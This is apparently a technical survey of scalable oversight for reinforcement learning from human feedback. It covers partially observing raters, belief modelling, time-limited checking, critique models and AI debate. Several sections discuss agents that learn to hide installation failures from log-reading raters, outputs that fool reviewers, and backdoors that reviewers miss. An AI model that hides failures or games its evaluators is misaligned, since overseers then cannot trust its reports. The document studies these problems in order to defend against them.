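| Setting | Ordinary training | Training that uses B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, log normally |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Install, log normally | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
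| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Install with a verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The corrected training found the best policy in three of the four settings. The theory predicts both NumPy results, because that example has no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first CUDA setting to its remaining ambiguity. The second CUDA setting is just as ambiguous, and they attribute its success to luck. All ten training runs ended with the same policy, so the luck seems to come from the optimiser's tendency to reach certain fitting returns over others, not from chance differences between runs.

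It is fair to call this luck, because the apparent return, which ordinary training learns, also fits the labels in both CUDA settings. It gives equal scores to courses of events that produce the same log, so averaging those scores with the correct B doesn't change them, as long as the rater considers only explanations that match the log. State rewards can reproduce the apparent return in the CUDA example, so the corrected training could have learned it and repeated the original mistake. In the NumPy example, no state rewards can reproduce it, so the corrected training can't learn it.

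Using B can even lead to worse policies than ordinary training does. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the returns that fit have this effect. They suggest that future work look for learning methods that act cautiously when several returns fit.

A successful correction may also look like a failure to the people who gave the labels. In the second CUDA setting, the rater values stopping after the drivers at −4.4 and the doomed installation at −2.5, and would therefore prefer the old agent to the corrected one. The correction changes the reward model but not the rater's beliefs, so developers can't rely on the same raters to judge whether it worked.

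### Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs

The main objection to this approach is that developers don't have B. Realistic tasks have far too many possible courses of events to list, and beliefs differ from person to person. Even for a perfectly rational rater, developers would have to specify which policies the rater considers possible and how likely the rater thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues raise these problems themselves.

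The developers also cannot recover the raters' beliefs from the labels, because different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same labels. Armstrong and Mindermann made the same point about values and biases in general. In the CUDA example, a rater who is 50% sure that a silent log conceals a failure and sets the penalty for concealment at 1 values the log at −2. So does a rater who is 30% sure and sets the penalty at 5. They give identical labels, yet a hidden failure is worth −5 to the first rater and −9 to the second. To tell them apart, the developers would need other evidence, such as the raters' own accounts of what they think happened.

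One reply is that the model of the rater's beliefs need not be exact. Theorem 5.4 of the paper covers cases where there is no ambiguity but the assumed matrix is slightly wrong. If the developers choose the return whose expected values under the assumed beliefs are closest to the rater's actual expected values, the error in that return is at most proportional to the error in the matrix. A similar bound limits how much value the resulting policy loses. The constant of proportionality depends on B and can become very large when B is close to leaving an ambiguity.

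In the NumPy example, an error in this constant can change which behavior training favors. If the rater's trust is 90% and the developers assume 80%, they estimate the value of a quiet success as 4.5 / 0.8, or about 5.6, instead of 5. Quiet installation still comes out best. If the trust is 10% and they assume 20%, their estimate is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Quiet installation then appears to add only 0.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for verbose installation, so training again fills the log with text that nobody wanted. Both assumptions are off by ten percentage points, but the second has a larger effect because the distrustful rater's labels carry much less information about quiet successes.

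The approach has one advantage over ordinary training. A rater's beliefs about an agent go out of date as training changes the agent, but the model assumes that the rater's values stay the same. If developers can recover those values, the existing labels remain usable after the policy changes, because developers need to know only what the rater believed when giving each label.

### Beliefs about features

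Lang and Forré answer the objection by taking up the earlier paper's suggestion to model beliefs about features, which are high-level properties such as whether a program runs or a story is scary. Each course of events s has feature i to some true degree f_i(s). A rater who sees the observation o believes that the feature is present to the degree b_i(o). The rater also gives each feature a weight w_i, which is positive for features the rater likes and negative for those the rater dislikes. The true return and the rater's rating are then

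G(s) = Σ f_i(s) w_i
rating(o) = Σ b_i(o) w_i, both summed over all features.

Because both sums use the same weights, the developers can work out the weights from the ratings and the believed features, and then apply them to the true features. The main theory assumes that the rater can give a number for each observation, and an appendix covers comparisons. The earlier paper's belief matrix is a special case in which each feature is a single transition between states, and its believed degree is the number of times the rater expects that transition to have occurred.

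This version also covers raters who see everything but misjudge it, since b can differ from f even when o is the complete output. In one of the paper's examples, a rater judges four blocks of code by four features, one of which is whether the code contains a vulnerability. One block does, but the rater misses it. Because the rater never believes a vulnerability is present, the ratings carry no information about that feature's weight and are compatible even with a return that rewards vulnerabilities.

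The problem disappears if the rater also reads a fifth block and notices the vulnerability in it. Suppose the rater gives this block −8 and gives 2 to the block with the unnoticed vulnerability, and the two blocks look the same to the rater apart from the vulnerability. The weight of a vulnerability must then be −10. Because the developers know that the rater missed a vulnerability in the other block, they can correct its value from 2 to −8.

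Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater attributed to some output. A few well-chosen examples may be enough to meet this condition. In another of their examples, a child rates four stories, and they use her ratings to calculate how much weight she gives to rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. They can then use these weights to calculate the value of every other story whose features are known.

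This needs much less from the rater but a great deal from the developers, who must know the true features of every output as well as the rater's beliefs about them. In the code example, somebody has to know about the vulnerability that the rater missed. So the method can supply a missing judgment about how bad a fault is, but only after somebody has found the fault by other means.

### Belief models that only cover the true one

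Since nobody has a list of a real rater's features either, Lang and Forré relax the requirement again. They ask for a substitute model that "covers" the true one, meaning that for any weights the rater might have, some weights in the substitute produce the same ratings and the same true returns. The substitute's features may be completely different from the rater's. If the substitute is also complete, any of its weights that reproduce the ratings will give the correct return, so the developers don't need to find out how the rater thinks.

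Lang and Forré also give a condition that guarantees covering. The condition is that each of the rater's features is a weighted sum of the substitute's features, with the same weights for what really happened and for what the rater believes.

A richer set of features makes covering easier but completeness harder. A covering model never has less ambiguity than the true one and may have more. In Lang and Forré's example, a rater looks from below at a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater cares about their relative positions but not which way round the scene is. A model that allows different rewards for mirror-image scenes covers the rater's model, but it leaves an ambiguity because some mirror images look identical from below. Requiring mirror images to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity. The developers had to supply this knowledge of the rater's values, since the feedback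 could not provide it.

For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as language models. The features would be the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes an input. One set of features would represent the full behaviour, and the other would represent what the rater believes on seeing the observation. Developers would use supervised learning to find weights that predict the ratings from the second set, then apply those weights to the first set to score the behaviour.

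Their optimism comes from research on sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal representations linearly onto features that people can interpret. If the rater's concepts are among these features, part of the required translation already exists. This is an argument by analogy, and it leaves two gaps. The translation also has to work for the rater's mistaken beliefs, which a representation of the facts might not contain. A representation with more numbers also requires more varied rated examples to determine all the weights that matter.

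Lang and Forré describe their work as theoretical and this proposal as preliminary, and they hope it will lead to experiments. The four installation cases tested a correction for beliefs, but not whether anyone could estimate a real rater's beliefs well enough to apply it.

### What raters expect the agent to be able to do

A rater who sees everything in a clip may still have false beliefs about what happens after it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that takes a short route along a cliff. The route saves time if the car drives perfectly, but a clumsy driver would do better on a longer one. A rater who overestimates the car's skill may prefer the clip of the cliff road, and so teach the car to take a route it can't drive safely.

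In this model, raters compare the actions in two clips by judging how much better each action is than the agent's usual choice in that situation. This judgment depends on how they expect the agent to behave afterwards. The ideal belief about that behaviour is one that leads raters to give labels that train the best policy achievable. It need not be a belief that the agent will act perfectly, since limited data or clumsy hardware may make perfect behaviour impossible.

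Their main theorem limits the damage from a wrong belief. Let δ be the difference between the rater's estimate of one action's long-run value in one state and the ideal estimate. The trained policy then loses at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A small δ may leave the rater's preferred action unchanged, in which case nothing is lost. If δ is large enough to change it, the agent takes the wrong action whenever it reaches that state, and each visit costs at most δ. Counting later visits for less, the visits add up to at most 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the limit is a hundred times δ, so it gives little reassurance in long tasks.

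The proof also makes the strong assumptions that raters compare single actions without random error, that the policy stores a separate choice for every state, and that training fits every label. The ideal belief must be accurate about the value of actions, not just produce the best labels. Dandekar and colleagues extend the limit to several wrong estimates by using the largest δ, but this seems to fail when two of them concern the same state. For example, if γ = 0 and two actions are worth 10 and 8.2, a rater who values them at 9 and 9.2 is off by 1 on each, prefers the worse action and loses 1.8. A limit twice as high would cover this case.

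The researchers tested the idea in a small grid with cliffs, using an agent that sometimes moved at random and a synthetic rater who assumed some rate of random moves. When the agent made no random moves, a rater who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while raters with wrong beliefs produced at most 3.49. When half of the moves were random, the correct belief gave −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who expected none. The correct belief was best at three of the four rates tested, but at 10% the rater did better by expecting no random moves. Smaller mistakes were not always less harmful. The worst result for the half-random agent came from a rater who assumed 10%, even though assuming zero was further from the truth.

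They also ran a study in which people watched pairs of clips of a simulated car and chose between faster and more cautious driving. Some participants first saw a video of the car driving well, some saw it crash, and a control group saw neither. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. This is evidence that beliefs about an agent's skill can change human labels. The study did not train a car on these labels, so it can't show whether better-informed raters would have produced a better driver.

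Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting the rater's beliefs instead of modelling them. Developers could show raters typical behaviour from the current policy before asking for labels, and repeat this during training. This might also help a rater who sees only part of each episode, who would interpret a log that shows no failures better after learning how often the agent hides them. More logs would not teach the rater this, because the hidden failures don't appear in them. Developers would have to show complete episodes and choose them fairly. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a developer could steer the labels by leaving out the agent's failures.

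### Paying for a full view

Developers can also pay for some labels from raters who see everything and combine them with many cheap labels from raters who see only part. Lang and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to modelling raters' beliefs, and cite *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* by Mallen and Belrose (2024) on the trade-off between the two kinds of label.

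The theory of ambiguity indicates which costly labels are worth buying. A fully informed rater who compares the two kinds of successful CUDA installation is equally likely to choose either, so x = y, and since 0.8x + 0.2y = 11, both equal 11. Comparing an agent that stopped after the drivers with one that hid a failure would resolve the silent log in the same way. The rater learns nothing new from a full view of a visible failure, because the log already shows it. A random sample of costly labels could therefore spend much of the budget on cases that the cheap labels had already settled.

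Some of these comparisons make B unnecessary. An informed rater who compares stopping with a logged failure knows what happened in both, so the label reveals the gap of 5 between them regardless of what other raters would have guessed from the silent log. The developers can choose such comparisons without knowing what anyone believes, as long as they know which courses of events look alike.

Giving the rater a full view is easier for some tasks than others. For the installer, someone could rerun the command with error messages switched on. But when an agent has worked for hours across many websites and files, the record may take just as long to read. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the rater question the policy about what happened, but this depends on eliciting the model's latent knowledge, which is an unsolved problem. Even with the complete record, a rater may be unable to judge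 it in the time available.

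## Outputs that take longer to check than the rater has

The belief models ignore the time that judging takes, because their rater computes an expected value from the observations without effort. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a rater who runs out of time using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. The paper mainly proposes training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge, but it starts from a simpler model of what ordinary training can achieve when the judge's time is limited.

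### Finding an answer and checking one

The model replaces the human with a fast algorithm H, which reads a question q and outputs true or false. An algorithm is fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the steps grow as the square of the length, for example, doubling the length multiplies them by about four. An algorithm that tries every string of n bits is not fast, because each extra bit doubles its work. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some fast algorithm can answer.

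If the rater answers questions directly and an AI system learns to copy the answers, the system computes H(q), the rater's answer to question q. This limits it to questions in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues treat this case as supervised learning. A large enough model can imitate any such rater but can't go beyond what the rater knows, except by averaging out unsystematic errors.

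Training on the rater's approval asks less of the rater. The system now supplies some evidence x along with its answer, and the rater only runs H(q, x) to see whether the evidence holds up. With a capable enough system, this reaches every question for which

there is a short x such that H(q, x) = 1.

These questions make up the class NP, and x is the witness. The rater does not need to know how to find x. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot with unfamiliar controls that does a backflip. A person who could not make the robot do a backflip can still recognise one. NP contains P, because a rater who can answer the question alone can ignore the witness. Most computer scientists believe NP is larger, but nobody has proved it.

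Finding a number's factors can take much longer than checking them. To find out whether 8051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, someone who tries the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, which divides it. Someone who receives the witness, 83 and 97, needs only one multiplication. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Checking the two factors takes a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible.

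It is much harder to support the claim that a program has no bug than the claim that it has one. A bug often has a short witness, an input on which the program gives the wrong output. The obvious way to show that no such input exists is to run the program on every input, but a program that reads 100 bits has about 10³⁰ of them. Claims that a single counterexample can quickly refute belong to a class called co-NP, and nobody knows how to give all of them short witnesses. Some programs come with an easily checked proof of correctness, usually because the programmer wrote them with the proof in mind.

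If there is no limit on how long a program may run, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it does what it should. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of this theorem for tools that check claims about programs. A particular program may still be easy to check.

### What approval rewards

Let A(x) be the probability that the rater approves an output x. Suppose every right output carries a witness, and the rater's check accepts all right outputs and rejects all others. Then A is 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones, so a policy with the highest possible approval produces a right output whenever one exists. This holds however the system found the output, so a rater can train a system to do things the rater can't do.

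The argument assumes that the system can find the witness. Irving and colleagues give their models unlimited computing power, so that the rater's feedback is the only constraint. In practice, a system trained to factorise 2,000-digit numbers would nearly always fail, but the rater would know it had failed.

When no witness exists, the rater can only do a partial check, such as running a program on a few inputs or rereading the steps that look doubtful. A(x) is then the probability that this check finds nothing wrong. If the rater raises no false alarms, a flawless output gets full approval, but so does a flawed output whose flaw the check never catches. Approval therefore doesn't determine which of the two the policy learns. If flawless outputs are rare and flawed ones that pass the check are common, training will probably find a flawed one first.

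Training uses a reward model in the rater's place. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model can learn to check answers it can't produce, for models that score an answer by how much more likely training has made it. Such a model needs to raise the probability of right answers by at most a constant factor to score them above wrong ones by a set margin. If a right answer started with a probability of one in a billion, even a hundredfold increase would leave it at one in ten million. The paper illustrates this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check and, in general, very hard to find. However, a reward model fitted to a rater's labels can still learn only the check that the rater performed.

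### Checking 40 steps

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A system writes a solution with 200 steps, and the rater has time to check 40 of them, chosen at random. The rater always recognises a wrong step on reading it and approves the solution if all 40 steps are right. If exactly one step is wrong, it falls outside the sample with probability 160/200, so the rater approves the solution 80% of the time. If two are wrong, both have to fall outside, which happens with probability 160/200 × 159/199, or 64%. For n steps, k of them wrong, and a checking budget of m steps, the chance of approval is a product of k such fractions:

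(n − m)/n × (n − m − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − m − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

The next table applies the same budget of 40 steps to solutions of two lengths.

| Wrong steps | Approval, 200-step solution | Approval, 2,000-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 5 | 32% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% |

The labels are least reliable for the subtlest errors. For 200-step solutions, training is still quite useful, since a policy that cuts its mistakes from ten to one raises its approval rate from 10% to 80%. Correcting the last mistake adds another 20 percentage points. For 2,000-step solutions, that last correction adds only 2 points, so a little extra effort or a slightly worse style could outweigh it. To catch a single mistake 80% of the time, the rater would have to read 160 steps of the shorter solution and 1,600 of the longer one.

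Suppose a rater compares a flawless solution with one that has a single wrong step, and has time to check 40 steps of each. If the rater finds the mistake, they pick the flawless solution; otherwise they pick at random. When each solution has 200 steps, the rater picks the flawless one in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of comparisons. At 2,000 steps, this falls to 51%. Both figures are above one half, so with enough labels the reward model would still learn the right order.

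The order can reverse if raters who find no flaw have another way of breaking ties. If they pick the flawed solution 70% of the time because it reads better, the flawless solution wins only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of comparisons at 200 steps and 31% at 2,000. The order reverses once these raters favour the better-written solution more than 62.5% of the time at 200 steps, or more than about 51% at 2,000. In this example, a shortage of time alone only weakens the labels, but the weaker they are, the smaller the bias needed to reverse them. Choosing at random which steps to check also protects the rater, because a policy could learn to put its mistakes in any part that raters tend to skip.

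In complexity theory, the whole 200-step solution would count as a witness because the time needed to check it grows only in proportion to its length, but it is too long for this rater to check in the time available. An objection to the solution may be short enough, because once somebody names the wrong step, the rater has to check only that step.

### Critiques as short witnesses

OpenAI tested this kind of help on language models that newer systems have long since surpassed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. The training data included more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 short stories and articles.

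In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, and some of them also saw eight critiques written by the model. The researchers had asked some summary writers to plant a flaw that would be hard to spot, and those writers later judged whether the raters had found it. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them (both ±5 percentage points). For summaries written by the model, the critiques raised the share in which raters found a flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

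The raters could have accepted bad critiques, which would have made the help look better than it was. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% of critiques written without help. By this measure, assisted raters found more flaws with almost no loss in the quality of their critiques.

The model of a time-limited rater only partly fits the missed flaws, because these raters had no time limit. The researchers had told them to take enough time to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, but to read no more of the text than they needed. Unassisted raters still missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws. The time spent checking therefore depends on when the rater decides to stop, and a rater who has seen nothing wrong may stop early.

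In an appendix on the theory behind their experiment, Saunders and colleagues follow Irving and colleagues in treating humans as polynomial-time machines and models as computationally unlimited. Training on demonstrations then reaches P, and training on evaluations reaches NP and co-NP. In a table, they describe the incentive in training on evaluations as giving outputs that humans don't find flaws in. Such outputs are guaranteed to be right only if humans find every flaw. With critiques, the rater approves an answer if no critique of it holds up, which takes the process one level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes. Further rounds lead to debate, which can in theory reach the larger class PSPACE.

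### Producing, judging and explaining

Saunders and colleagues also measured how well the same model produced answers, judged them and explained their flaws. For production, they took the average quality of a single answer. For judging, they drew two answers to a question and kept the one that the model considered less likely to be flawed. For explaining, they had the model criticise both answers, asked a human how valid and severe each critique was, and kept the answer with the less damaging critique. Any improvement over a single answer measures the value of the judgment or critique. They ran the comparison on summaries and on artificial tasks with known solutions, using a program in place of the human for the artificial tasks.

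Choosing between two answers improved quality on every task the models could do at all, whichever method was used to choose. To that extent, the models were better at checking answers than at producing them. Explaining did better than judging on addition and multiple-choice reading questions, but worse on summaries and 3-SAT.

In the 3-SAT task, the model has to assign true or false to a set of variables so that every condition in a list holds. One failed condition is enough to prove an assignment wrong. Surprisingly, the models were better at telling that an assignment was wrong than at pointing to the failed condition. A model may therefore fail to give a short proof of an error even when one exists. On summaries, the models were also better at judging than at explaining, and the gap stayed about the same as they grew. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models still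 had relevant knowledge that they didn't put into words.

They have several reservations about these measurements. Explaining had an unfair advantage, since a human or a program with the right answers checked each critique. Judging may have had one too, if the model learned to recognise the writing style of careless authors. Summaries had no independent standard of quality, so those results depended on raters, and the planted flaws showed that raters missed a lot.

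Raters found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the answers from the weakest models and in over 30% of those from the strongest. Some of this increase must be real improvement, but the figure would also rise if stronger models made mistakes that were harder to notice. The models' own critiques also improved with model size, even though the answers they criticised became harder to fault.

### What later experiments found

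Jan Leike, who co-wrote the critiques paper, described two later OpenAI experiments in a talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, researchers trained a model to point out bugs that people had inserted into code written by ChatGPT. This critic missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. But the test resembled the critic's training, and the researchers cared more about whether the critic helped people, so they asked people to tell working programs from failing ones without running the code. People who had the critic were more accurate on average, but the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

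In the other experiment, which is closer to the case of a time-limited rater, people had 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to a school mathematics problem was right. When the researchers trained the model only to get the answers right, people judged its solutions less accurately as training went on. The researchers then trained one model to solve problems correctly, another to write wrong solutions that looked right, and a small model to tell the two apart. Over successive rounds, people judged the solutions more accurately and in less time.

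How easy an answer is to check therefore depends partly on how the system learned to write it. The model trained to write checkable answers solved far fewer problems than it probably could have. Leike suggested that a model could think at length first and then write a readable solution, but the researchers hadn't tried this. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, not human approval, so the drop in raters' accuracy under that training doesn't show a policy learning to fool them. The solutions became harder to judge even though nothing rewarded the model for misleading people.

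Checking advanced mathematics takes a lot of work even when people have enough time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed over 500 hours of human labour to mark the individual steps of AI-written solutions to recent, difficult problems. They used these marks to test how well 29 automated raters could find mistakes in single steps. Apart from a few that did well, the open-source raters lagged behind the closed ones. In the summer of 2026, *AdvancedMathBench* reported that frontier models still missed critical errors when they checked advanced proofs. It also found that the models' abilities to write and to check proofs followed different patterns, so a model's skill at writing proofs is a poor guide to how far to trust its checking.

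Checking may have less of an advantage over producing when the output is a fact. A date stated alone comes with no evidence, so a reader without a reference book needs much the same knowledge to confirm it as to supply it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses earlier measurements that found no gap between how well a model called Qwen-2 produced and checked answers to a standard set of factual questions. The paper attributes this result to the training data's heavy coverage of those facts, and argues that the gap does exist for facts. It also mentions research on a different type of task, in which models appeared to be better at producing outputs than at checking them.

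### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for human oversight of AI depends on how generally checking work is easier than doing it. Leike's 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes the idea that evaluation is easier than generation as a very general principle. He wanted AI systems to do AI safety research while people evaluated the results, which would save effort only if evaluating research took less effort than doing it.

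He supported the principle with the complexity class NP and with everyday cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well themselves. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, though he admitted that they do badly with nutritional supplements, which take laboratory equipment to check properly. His most detailed case is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet in an experiment two committees made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of papers.

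The 77% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random fifth of the papers would agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68). Committees can also agree and be wrong if they both miss the same flaw. The committees did agree 94% of the time on accepting the papers with the highest ratings, which suggests that reviewers share a standard, but not that they catch subtle errors.

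*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves that some otherwise intractable generation problems become tractable with a checker that can tell whether an unfinished output can still lead to an acceptable result. Raters often could not do this, since judging whether the first half of a proof can be completed may be as hard as completing it.

The main objection is that NP is a biased sample, because by definition it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that NP is larger than P therefore supports the claim that checking is easier than solving only for those problems. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Multiplying two large primes is also easy, but someone who sees only the product would have great difficulty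 confirming that it has exactly two prime factors.

Both sides can appeal to the mathematics because they mean different things by "producing". If the task is to answer a fixed yes-or-no question, checking is never harder than answering, since the checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer alone. But if the task is to make an object with some property, the maker chooses the object and may know things about it that a checker has to rediscover. The person who multiplied the two primes, for example, already knows the factors, and checking becomes easy again if they share them.

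A rater could therefore require a witness, meaning evidence of correctness that can be checked quickly, and reject every output that isn't clearly correct, just as a customer who asks for a program that halts can return any program that doesn't obviously halt. This would protect the rater from much of the danger, as long as the outputs that look clearly correct are correct. But it would also reject good work that has no short witness, much as ordinary training never picked the quiet NumPy installation.

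The protection weakens when something is searching for outputs that only look right. A commenter on the discussion page *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting safety research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. On this view, evaluation is no easier than generation when the main problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people optimise for it. Someone replies that it is very unclear how big that problem is for alignment research.

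In his essay, Leike concedes that inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than others, though he thinks they might still be easier to evaluate than to produce. He gives the example of someone who plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would miss it in the code. He also suggests that when a reviewer can't run code for fear of what it would do, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

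A more modest version of his principle holds up better against these objections. In a separate talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argued that confirming a bug is much easier than finding it, provided somebody names the line and an input that triggers it. This requires only that flaws can be shown with brief evidence, which is possible for many more tasks than showing correctness that way. It also allows for outputs built to deceive, if another system can find the flaw and has an incentive to report it.

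Leike acknowledged that an assistant might not find every bug, so some may remain even after a rater confirms all the ones it reports. He added that proving a bug might take a test case so complicated that the rater would need another assistant to check it. In his view, the difficult part is knowing when the assistant is trustworthy.

Leike argued that if safety research were as hard to evaluate as to do, human researchers would already be in trouble, because anyone who found a solution would be unable to convince others of it. Progress therefore depends on being able to evaluate research, but a research community can take years to do so. A rater who has an hour to evaluate the same research may reach a confident but wrong judgment.

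### Why the classes are only an analogy

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and complexity classes do leave out much of a real rater's situation. P and NP describe how work grows with the size of the question, in the worst case, across an infinite family of questions. A few questions in a family may be very hard even though most of the ones people actually meet are easy. A single program or summary doesn't belong to a complexity class, so no theorem about NP can show whether a rater has time to check it.

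A polynomial-time check can still take far longer than a human rater has. A check that takes n³ operations counts as fast in complexity theory, but it takes eight billion operations for a 2,000-step solution. In the 40-step example, checking takes only polynomial time, yet the rater still approves 98% of long solutions that contain one mistake. The ratio of the rater's checking time to the output's length is more useful for predicting label errors than the problem's complexity class.

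The algorithm H also gives a fixed and correct verdict on every witness, while people get tired and misread things. Many questions that raters face, such as which of two replies is more helpful, have no definite answer for H to compute. Saunders and colleagues point out that some tasks may not break down into easier checks. For example, a rater judging a plan for dealing with climate change might first have to settle complex economic questions, which might depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

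## Debate between models as help for a rater who lacks time

A rater who has no time to check a long solution can quickly confirm a mistake in it if someone points out the step. Debate rewards a second AI system for doing this successfully. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each give an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the rater then decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so Bob benefits from any error of Alice's that he can get the rater to see.

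The rater now judges a debate instead of an output. Developers can fit a reward model to these verdicts, as they do with ordinary comparisons, so people have to judge only some of the debates. Developers need the debates only for training, and afterwards Alice can answer without one.

### How a dispute narrows to one step

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A rater who stopped listening too early could easily have picked the wrong side. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the rater's mind.

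The two systems follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons that line, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. The tree of possible arguments and replies is far too large for the rater to read, but if both sides are strong, the single path they take is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between two professionals is evidence about which of them plays better.

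In mathematics, the narrowing can be exact. Irving and colleagues use the task of counting the primes up to some large number. In a small version, Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range the same way.

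| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51 to 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76 to 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89 to 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 89 to 94 | 1 | 2 |
| 89 to 91 | 1 | 2 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

Alice ends up claiming that 91 is prime. The rater has only had to check some additions and test that one number, which equals 7 × 13. Each split halves the range, so doubling the range adds only one round. The same method works for a solution of 2,000 steps if Alice can state where the calculation stands at any point, and 11 rounds are enough to isolate one step.

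### Why ideal debate reaches PSPACE

In NP, a single witness x has to pass the rater's check H. A debate adds replies. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one, Alice wins when there is an x such that H accepts it whatever y Bob answers. With more rounds, "there is" and "for every" alternate:

there is x₀ such that for every x₁ there is x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Each fixed number of debate rounds gives one level of a hierarchy of complexity classes. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the class is PSPACE, which contains the questions an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

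The halving trick shows why. An algorithm with limited memory can still run for an exponential number of steps, so nobody could read a record of its run, but the contents of its memory at any one moment are short enough to state. Alice states them at the midpoint, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this on the disputed half until, after polynomially many rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the rater can check. Debate of polynomial length also can't go beyond PSPACE, because an algorithm can find the best play by exploring the tree one branch at a time and reusing its memory.

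The theorem assumes that systems with unlimited computing power play optimally and that H judges the last step correctly. Whether real debates favour the truth depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, but they regard it as an empirical question that may have different answers in different settings. In their own very simple experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

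### How little the rater has to read

A polynomial-time rater might still have to read a very long debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of it the rater needs. They define the debate query complexity of a function f, or DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a rater must read, from the input and the debate together, to decide f correctly whenever the honest side plays well. Their main theorem, for inputs of n bits, is

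PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice that may depend on the input's length but not on its content. The theorem shows that a rater can decide a function through debate by reading a number of bits proportional to log n if and only if the function is in this class.

In the proof, the debaters do the computation and the rater checks one step. Suppose a circuit of m logic gates could read the whole debate and decide who won. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The rater reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ m bits, and three more bits for its claimed output and two inputs, so DQC(f) ≤ log₂ m + 3. The lower bound is log₂ n queries for a function that depends on all n bits of its input. Letting the rater choose at random what to read hardly helps, since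 a rater who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

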